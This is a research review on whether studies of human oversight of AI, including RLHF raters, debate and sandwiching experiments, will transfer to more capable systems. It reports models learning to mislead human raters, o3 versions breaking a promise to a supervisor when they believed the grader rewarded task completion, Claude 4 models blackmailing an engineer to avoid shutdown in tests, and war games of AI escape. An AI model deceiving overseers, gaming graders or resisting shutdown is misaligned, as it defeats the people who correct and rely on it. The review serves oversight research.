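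Pearl and Bareinboim track such problems with a causal diagram, marking every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Marking all of them means assuming that the populations share no mechanism, so no finding can transfer. Anyone who argues that no findings will transfer is in effect marking them all. Someone arguing more carefully would mark the kinds of harm the system produces, and probably how well it hides them, but might leave unmarked how long a person can concentrate. Researchers often avoid this sort of detail because, as Pearl and Bareinboim put it, "threats are safer to cite than assumptions".

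### How much depends on the ability gap

The gap in ability clearly matters, but how much it matters depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this using AI models as both overseers and overseen. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. The models played four games: judging debates, looking for hidden faults, or backdoors, in code, the party game Mafia, in which players try to spot a liar, and a war game in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

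Engels and colleagues used the results to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model stood 400 points above the overseer in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each oversee the next. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the war game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. With backdoors, ability helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, although these were no better hidden.

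The model also allows for tasks where extra ability stops helping. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one is far better at other things. On a task like that, a growing gap in general ability would eventually stop mattering to the overseer. This is a reason not to treat "the gap" as a single quantity that settles every case, though it doesn't show how people would perform in the same roles.

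Some findings about overseers have little to do with their ability. A person who has to read a thousand reports a day will miss things even if they could have written every one of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there is no known research on how people could oversee AI output in bulk, such as everything that automated AI researchers would write and test. The objection that existing studies will not transfer is premature for bulk oversight, because hardly any such studies exist.

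Other findings may fail to transfer long before anyone builds a superhuman system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, criticises much of the experimental literature for relying on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and describes a disconnect between oversight research and what people do at work. This criticism supports some scepticism about human-user research, but the obvious remedy is to study overseers doing their real jobs.

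### Whether the change is sudden

AI systems will almost certainly keep improving relative to their overseers, but they will improve unevenly. People may still catch some things that a better-scoring model misses, as the raters did in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. Overseers may also get better tools, so the gap that matters is between the system and a person with whatever help is available.

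Changes in kind are harder to deal with than a wider gap. *Lessons from External Review* objects that DeepMind assumed, without showing it, that oversight would work at least as well on AI systems as on human employees. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and they can produce more than anyone can review. Many copies of one model may also share the same fault, whereas a company's employees are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. A system may also have narrow superhuman skills that prevent the reviewer from following its work.

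Only the last of these differences concerns ability. Researchers can study the others now, because a fairly weak agent can flood a reviewer with output as well as a strong one, and a thousand copies of it will share its faults.

The shortage of realistic systems to study is also easing. When Karnofsky wrote about it, researchers had few systems that seemed to deceive or manipulate their supervisors. The external review cites DeepMind's tests, in which current models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

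If ability rises gradually, researchers can repeat a study with each new generation of models and see which results change. A finding then only has to hold from one generation to the next before it is tested again. This works only if the studies keep up with the models. Recruiting and testing people takes time, and Karnofsky worries that by the time suitable systems exist, companies will be copying and deploying them very quickly.

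### Checking without understanding

Overseers can sometimes check work they do not understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's Claude and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

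The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
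3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools made the comparison.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof-checking programs accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

Only vetting the statement required human judgement about the mathematics. Understanding the proof is a separate task that has barely begun. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks of all 175,187 files finished without errors. His draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

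This proof is about seventeen times as long as the program that Burns and colleagues imagined nobody could supervise. Mathematicians could check it because they had a short, exact statement of what they wanted, and a program could compare the result with that statement. Nobody has such a statement for "safe to run" or "what the user intended", so the argument of Burns and colleagues still applies to most of what an assistant does. It does not apply to every task on which an AI system outperforms people, because a wide gap in ability defeats human oversight only when people have to judge the content itself and have no reliable alternative.

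The human part of checking a formal proof, reading the formal statement to see whether it matches the paper's theorem, can still go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, examines 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, around 45% of which came with Lean code. By its count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees the code may assume so. Researchers could test today whether mathematicians notice such a mismatch. The results should still apply fairly well as AI improves, because a stronger prover does not lengthen the statement a person has to read.

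### Failures usually transfer better than successes

Overseers who fail at an easy version of a task will probably fail at a harder one, but success at the easy version doesn't settle whether they would succeed at the harder one. Irving and Askell similarly find a negative result easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI advances. Karnofsky's examples of misleading evidence also involve apparent successes, such as Armstrong's clean record.

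The experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how to apply this. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model, which labelled examples for a larger model to learn from. Then they measured how much of the larger model's advantage survived:

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

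When GPT-4 learned standard language tasks from a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. The results were much poorer when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their good results may be too optimistic. GPT-4 had learned from human writing, so it had already seen plenty of work at the level they wanted to draw out of it, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work. A superhuman model might also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. The poor result on preferences came despite these advantages, so it deserves more weight as a warning.

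But some failures have temporary causes. In one of Irving and Askell's informal expert debates, lay judges believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not find out in time to correct them. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and every judge identified the honest side. The earlier failure came from a fault in the format, so it is very weak evidence about the limits of human judgement.

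Overseers may also fail because nobody has trained or selected them. Irving and Askell point to research on forecasting, where brief training in probability improved people's predictions even a year or two later. And a study may blame human judgement for the weakness of a tool. An AI assistant that is often wrong can make its user worse than no assistant at all, while a better version of it might help a great deal. Of all the negative findings in human-user research, those about poor assistants are probably the likeliest to expire as AI improves. (In the invented example above, anyone who dropped the assistant after the first study would have dropped the best option for the stronger system.)

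Successes can also transfer if they do not depend on a weak opponent. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof. That guarantee also covers proofs from a far stronger AI system. A study in which capable people tried hard to fool the overseers and failed would not give a guarantee, but it would be more reassuring than one in which nobody tried.

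### Which research serves stronger systems

Even if the sceptics are right and most findings fail to transfer, it would not follow that researchers should stop studying people. Researchers cannot experiment on systems that do not exist, so research meant for those systems has to use a substitute for some part of the setup. Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human, while Irving and Askell use humans in place of the AI.

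Burns and colleagues list as an advantage that their small-model method doesn't require working with people, which makes experiments fast. But they also acknowledge that weak models may make different errors from those people will make when supervising superhuman systems. Researchers have to study people's errors to find out how different they are. Research without human participants therefore has its own transfer problem, which human-user research can reduce. Whether human-user research is the best use of the next grant also depends on its cost and on who else is doing it.

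### Questions to ask about each role

How far the non-transfer argument applies to a given role depends on a few questions more specific than whether the AI system is "superhuman".

- **Must the human judge content beyond their ability?** A mathematician who confirms that a theorem says what it should does not have to follow the proof. A rater who must say which of two proofs is better, without a checker, does.
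- **Does the overseen party adapt to the overseer?** If so, catch rates from before it adapted are probably too high, and reweighting them will not be enough. It matters how quickly it adapts and whether the overseer can change methods in response.
- **Do errors accumulate?** Systematic errors among raters do, and so do errors along a chain of overseers. In the calculations by Engels and colleagues, where each model oversees the next, every step has to succeed. Five steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.
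- **Is the overseen party a model or an organisation?** Organisations adapt as well. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* recounts how Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, while on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. But people have been inspecting and penalising companies since long before AI, so much of the relevant evidence does not come from studies of AI users at all. A more capable model also does not automatically make a company's directors any harder to question, although they may well ask it for advice.

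## Human judgement as a training signal

To build a reward model, the developer has to turn raters' choices between answers into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference *d* between A's score and B's:

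*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. The developer infers the scores from people's choices. If 60% of people prefer A, the lead that fits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Most pairs have only one rater, so the reward model has to learn from patterns across many pairs rather than from vote counts on each pair. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives the penalty that training reduces. For each pair it is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.11 when *P* is 90% and 2.30 when *P* is 10%.

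The developer then trains the main model to score well without straying too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with the ideal solution to this problem (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × score)

Here *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model at first gives A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time when *β* is 1, 88% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 10. Real training only approximates this, but the example shows how a mild majority preference can lead a model to give the preferred answer almost every time, which is welcome if the majority is right.

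### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 101 raters independently judge which of two answers is correct, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel out. But if the wrong answer is persuasive enough that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The developer would then do much better to ask one rater, and adding more raters would make the majority even less accurate.

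The scores reflect the raters' choices. When 60% of raters pick the falsehood, it scores 0.41 higher than the other answer, and a model trained with *β* at 10 will give the falsehood 98% of the time. This can happen even if every rater is careful.

Random error only weakens the signal. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time but also press the wrong button one time in five. The correct answer's share of the votes falls to 56%, and its lead in log-odds shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24. Because it still leads, the developer can compensate by collecting more data.

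Wu tested how much random error reward models can tolerate by swapping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Halving the average gap between chosen and rejected answers took swapping about 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Swaps among the close calls did far more damage than the same number among the clear cases. The usual test of a reward model, how often it agrees with held-out human choices, is not very sensitive to small amounts of error. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels swapped, choosing the top-scoring answer out of 64 was no better than choosing at random, but the reward model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

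Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, is a common result of systematic error. Raters may favour an agreeable answer because it seems supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues show that counting which answer wins most pairs is not enough to predict what training will do. When training pushes gently, the direction depends on the average lead. Say that on nine pairs out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, and that on the tenth the flattery is so crude that only 2% do. The nine small leads add up to 3.65 and the one heavy defeat to 3.89, so on average the scores slightly favour the honest answers. (These figures are invented.)

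One study tested publicly available reward models on factual questions, each with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

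### Learning to convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Wen and colleagues trained small open models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the text available. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. Wen and colleagues compared these human verdicts with the known correct answers, both for the models before training and for the models after it.

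| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more accurate. Afterwards, the story model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the tests the students thought of.

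The experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the model gaming the reward. Without the story, the newer model learned almost nothing, but it did not game the reward either. The missing text alone may therefore not explain the original result. They did not repeat the human part or rerun the other two versions. They accept that the danger is real, and say that training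 on the reactions of users, rather than hired raters, has already had this effect in commercial systems.

The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. But the faulty setup resembles the situation that worries sceptics, in which a judge lacks the information to tell true from false and can only reward what sounds right. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy when the judge has that information. The non-transfer argument therefore depends more on the judge's access to the facts than on the model's general ability.

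### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater may also have no firm view to report. Wu asked 50 people to each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of each person's pairs, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which identified Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces.

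The swap came after the click, so it did not change the recorded choice. The experiment shows that people are not firmly committed to such choices, but it does not show that they chose badly. The second page also did not display the two answers side by side, so some participants may have forgotten which was which. The result matters most for developers who collect written explanations along with the choices, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a reason.

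More direct evidence comes from people who rated the same or very similar items more than once. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two existing datasets with 100-point scales. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

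Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion from people who form one on the spot, because those who form one still reveal something about what they care about. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 57% reflected no real preference and 32% a preference formed on the spot. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages do not describe ratings in general. They expect most people's preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better.

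Only some of this inconsistency would cancel out across raters. In the dataset on harmfulness, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Consistent raters are not necessarily right, since a rater who marks everything as extremely harmful is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

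A developer can find unstable ratings with little extra work by including a few repeated items. Repeated items do not reveal raters who consistently apply different standards from one another, such as one who reads "helpful" as "informative" and another who reads it as "comforting". The developer has to ask raters how they understood the question to find those differences.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

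A model can also learn to work out what earns a high score and aim for that, even where its developer wants something else. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish aiming for a high score from doing what the developer wants. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed.

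The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions.

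The pattern also held for trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of the company's leadership or an invented EU law. The relative influence of those three changed much less. On some tests, the growth in the grader's influence was small or uncertain.

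The experiment shows that honest behaviour can depend on what a model believes about its grader, and that more training can strengthen this dependence. The grader in these documents was an automated scoring program, so the experiment doesn't show a model exploiting human raters. If a model formed similar beliefs about human raters, though, it could exploit their weaknesses, and an error rate measured on an earlier model's answers would be too low. Better raters would not solve this problem, because a model that aims to please a very good judge behaves well only while it expects to be judged.

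### Where the signal comes from in 2026

Outsiders still find it hard to examine the human part of the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, calls the collection of human comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. Many new teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

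Human comparisons have probably gone from being the main way to steer a model to being one of several. Training recipes have changed a lot since 2022. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* starts with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with the classic three-step recipe. Some recent developers train separate specialist models, each on one kind of task, and then use them all to teach a single model. According to the RLHF Book, training on preferences mostly shapes style and qualities that are hard to measure, with a smaller gain in ability. Automatic checks do more for ability in mathematics and code.

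AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu tested fifteen models as judges, several of which were old by late 2026. When he calmly but falsely told them that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost always noticed. But when he reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge still gets systematic errors, though different ones.

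People also contribute to training by writing down principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic came to rely more on these principles. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the alignment training data, nearly all of which was human-feedback data from ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools. What the model learned from raters about conversation did not carry over well to its work as an agent, although the raters could have understood that work.

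The first remedy was to train a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like the tests, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's human-feedback training was even less effective, probably because that reward model was unreliable in such situations. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

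A much smaller dataset did equally well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, then revises it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, misconduct was 19%. The model trained on the revised advice also did better in a broader audit than models trained on near-copies of the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

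Anthropic reports that no main Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in this test. But the tests cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

In this approach, people write the principles and decide what to test, while a model writes and revises the examples. Fewer people take part, so the wording of each principle matters far more than any single rating.

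### Judging correctness and reporting values

The non-transfer argument is strong where raters must judge whether an answer is correct but cannot. As a model's mistakes become harder to see, raters' accuracy may fall from 60% to 40%, and training then starts to reward the mistakes. The model also adapts to the raters, and their shared errors accumulate. A finding that today's raters catch, say, 70% of the faults in a program is therefore weak evidence about a model whose faults they cannot understand. Automatic checks can do part of this work, and an AI assistant may help with some of the rest.

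It is much weaker where people report their own values or preferences. Suppose a hospital asks a patient how bluntly she wants to hear bad news. An AI might predict her answer better than her doctor could, but her answer determines whether the prediction is right. She does not become a worse authority on the matter as AI becomes more capable. She may have no settled view, and the wording of the question may sway her, but those problems already exist, so researchers can study them with today's systems and expect much of what they learn to apply to later ones.

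Stated preferences have two limits as a training signal. First, many of them contain a factual judgement. For example, someone who prefers one climate plan because she thinks it will cut emissions faster may be wrong about the emissions. The ordinary instruction to pick the better answer mixes values with correctness, so the developer cannot tell which of them a rater got wrong. Developers would learn more by asking people which outcome they want and finding out by other means which plan achieves it. Second, a very persuasive model could change what people want, so that their later answers partly reflect its influence.

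Today's findings about raters' known biases should also stay useful for longer. If people favour answers that agree with them, they will probably still do so when the answers come from a stronger model, though the size of the effect may change. Developers can measure such a bias now and correct for it. Shapira and colleagues, for example, propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They calculate how to do this while changing the rest of the training as little as possible, though they have not yet tested it in a full training run. The correction depends on knowing that the belief is false, so it would fail on questions that nobody can answer reliably.

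AISI asks whether pooling several raters' judgements, or giving more weight to confident ones, would improve alignment. Pooling reduces random error but makes a shared mistake more certain. Weighting by confidence helps only if confident raters are right more often. In the story task, Wen and colleagues found that people more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained. The experiment's flaws make this only a warning, but it suggests testing any such scheme on answers from a model already trained on the raters' judgements, since a scheme that works on answers from before that training may fail on later ones.

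### Predicting the verdict without asking

If an AI becomes good enough at predicting people, it may seem unnecessary to ask them even about their values. The AI could forecast what a panel would say about a proposal and act on the forecast without convening the panel. This would cost less, and there would be no actual panel for the AI to manipulate. Reward models already make crude forecasts of this kind when they predict what raters would choose.

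Someone still has to check the forecast, and the only thing to check it against is what people actually say. This need not take many people. If a forecast matches the panel's verdict in 95% of 400 randomly chosen new cases, its true accuracy on cases of that kind is very likely within about two percentage points of 95%. But the check provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of case, where developers would most want to rely on the forecast, so they would have to keep asking people as new kinds of case appear.

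Someone also has to decide which human verdict the AI should predict. A person may give one verdict after three minutes and another after a long discussion, and the rater who scored the two reactor requests gave 100 or 0 depending on the wording. An AI could predict all of these verdicts correctly, but that would not settle which should count. When the question is whether an answer is correct, even perfect predictions of human verdicts don't help. If 60% of raters would believe a persuasive falsehood, the AI will correctly predict that they prefer it.

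## Judging with AI assistance what people cannot judge alone

When raters cannot tell whether an answer is correct, a developer can give them an AI assistant to look up facts, point out a weak step or argue for a different answer. With that help, they may be able to judge work they could not judge alone. This is the main reply to the non-transfer argument. If it is right, advances in AI make the overseers more capable as well as the systems they oversee.

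### Imitating a future gap in ability

Testing this reply requires a model that outperforms its judges and someone who can tell whether the judges were right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get both, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, except consulting experts or anything experts have written. The experts mark the results only at the end.

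Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with plenty of discredited research and bad advice from social media. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice. They have a capable source that they cannot trust or easily check, and everyone may be in the same position with a superhuman system. In the experiment, though, doctors catch mistakes before a patient acts on them, and the researchers can try again with a better method. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, across many tasks and increasingly capable models, so that people can eventually trust those methods without experts.

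### An early success and a simpler explanation

Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version that used answer keys instead of experts. People chatted freely with an Anthropic model while answering multiple-choice questions. The questions either came from school, university and professional exams or were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
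|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Earlier estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The combination clearly beat both the people and the model. But the experiment was small, with five people on each task, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer from each group because that person had outscored the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked, an advantage nobody will have with a superhuman system. Even at its highest level of confidence, the group's combined vote on exam questions was wrong about one time in five.

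*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain could have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

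A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score

43% + 57% × 25% ≈ 57%

If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score

43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%

These figures match the results for people alone and for people with the model, and the model also scored 57% when asked plainly. The calculation shows that participants could have reached 75% without ever exposing a mistake by questioning the model. It assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, so it does not show what the participants did. The gain would disappear if the model could already answer every question the participants could.

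The story questions are harder to explain this way. Participants asked the model for a quotation containing the answer and then looked for it in the text. This method requires a source to check against, but it should stay useful for longer than knowing a few facts that the model lacks.

### More help, no more accuracy

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model was right 75% of the time, and told participants only that it was right most of the time.

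In the first, 192 people talked freely with the model, and half first read arguments it had written for both possible answers. Those who only talked were right 69% of the time and those who also read the arguments 73%, but Recchia and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did seem to help on questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

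In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers all read the model's written answer first, and half also received a model-written list of points to research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Ten other people who had only the web also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

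Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75%, slightly more than the participants' average in either experiment. Oversight is useful only if it does better than this, at least when all mistakes matter equally. Poor assistance probably caused part of the failure, since the models were old and experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research points would be useful. A better assistant might change the result. A more lasting worry is that the freelancers' research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes.

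### Two models arguing before a judge

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to prevent this by having a second model argue the other side. The judge can be a human or a weaker model. Training rewards each debater for convincing the judge, so each gains from exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose one model says that a 200-page contract contains no penalty for late delivery. Its opponent points to clause 41, and the judge needs to read only that clause. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. The debate will not settle a disagreement that depends on something the judge cannot assess even in isolation.

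*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials of debate, which had mixed results. Debate worked better when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, probably because they could pass on information from it. Without that advantage, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

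Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who start out wrong. They ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total, designed so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept a false account of American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over the specific claim, with three short turns each. The judges chose between the two versions of the claim before and after reading the debate.

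Judges who heard both sides in a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Other judges questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong, which resembles ordinary feedback where a rater hears only one side. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although they became more confident. Since a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time, about half of the improvement after the debate could have come from judges losing a false belief without learning which claim was true.

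Combining votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate together did not improve on the judges' individual verdicts. Voting helps only when most judges lean the right way, so this result would not carry over to debates where the false side usually persuades people.

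The debaters in this experiment argued for assigned claims and had not trained against these judges, so the results describe typical debates, not the most misleading ones a strong model could produce. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which training by debate reduced the tendency to exploit flaws in the reward, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is also risky, since debate raised one AI judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered another's from 72.3% to 47.5%.

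It is also unclear how debate will work as models improve. In the calculations by Engels and colleagues, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. This may be less reassuring than it sounds. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may just have known more of the answers.

In a related method, people judge criticism of the work instead of the work itself. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hard school mathematics. Participants scored 43.8% alone, and the larger of two models scored 63.3%. People who compared two of the model's solutions reached 68.8%, and those who also saw its critiques of the solutions reached 70.3%. With another layer of critiques, the score fell to 65.6%. These differences are small if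 the test had 64 questions, like the paper's others, because 70.3% is then only one question better than 68.8%. The more interesting result is that people who saw the model's solutions scored higher than the model, which had outscored people working alone.

### Mistakes that people and models do not share

An overseer who is worse than the model on average can still catch some of its mistakes. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the raters were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. The model alone scored 65.3%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score

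65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The human contribution is hard to replace with a second model, because the two models in the study, Sonnet and Gemini, shared more of their errors with each other than either did with people.

Shi and colleagues then tried to help the raters. 416 people gave 35,613 judgements, some without help and some with one of two kinds of AI assistance. In the first, raters saw Sonnet's three best answers with reasons, in random order. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

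| Help | Accuracy on all questions | When the helping model was wrong | When the helping model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Question split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but with either kind of help the raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. With the three candidate answers, even a perfect choice between the rater's answer and the model's would score only about 72%, because the raters' mistakes had become more like the model's. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the second kind of help had improved oversight.

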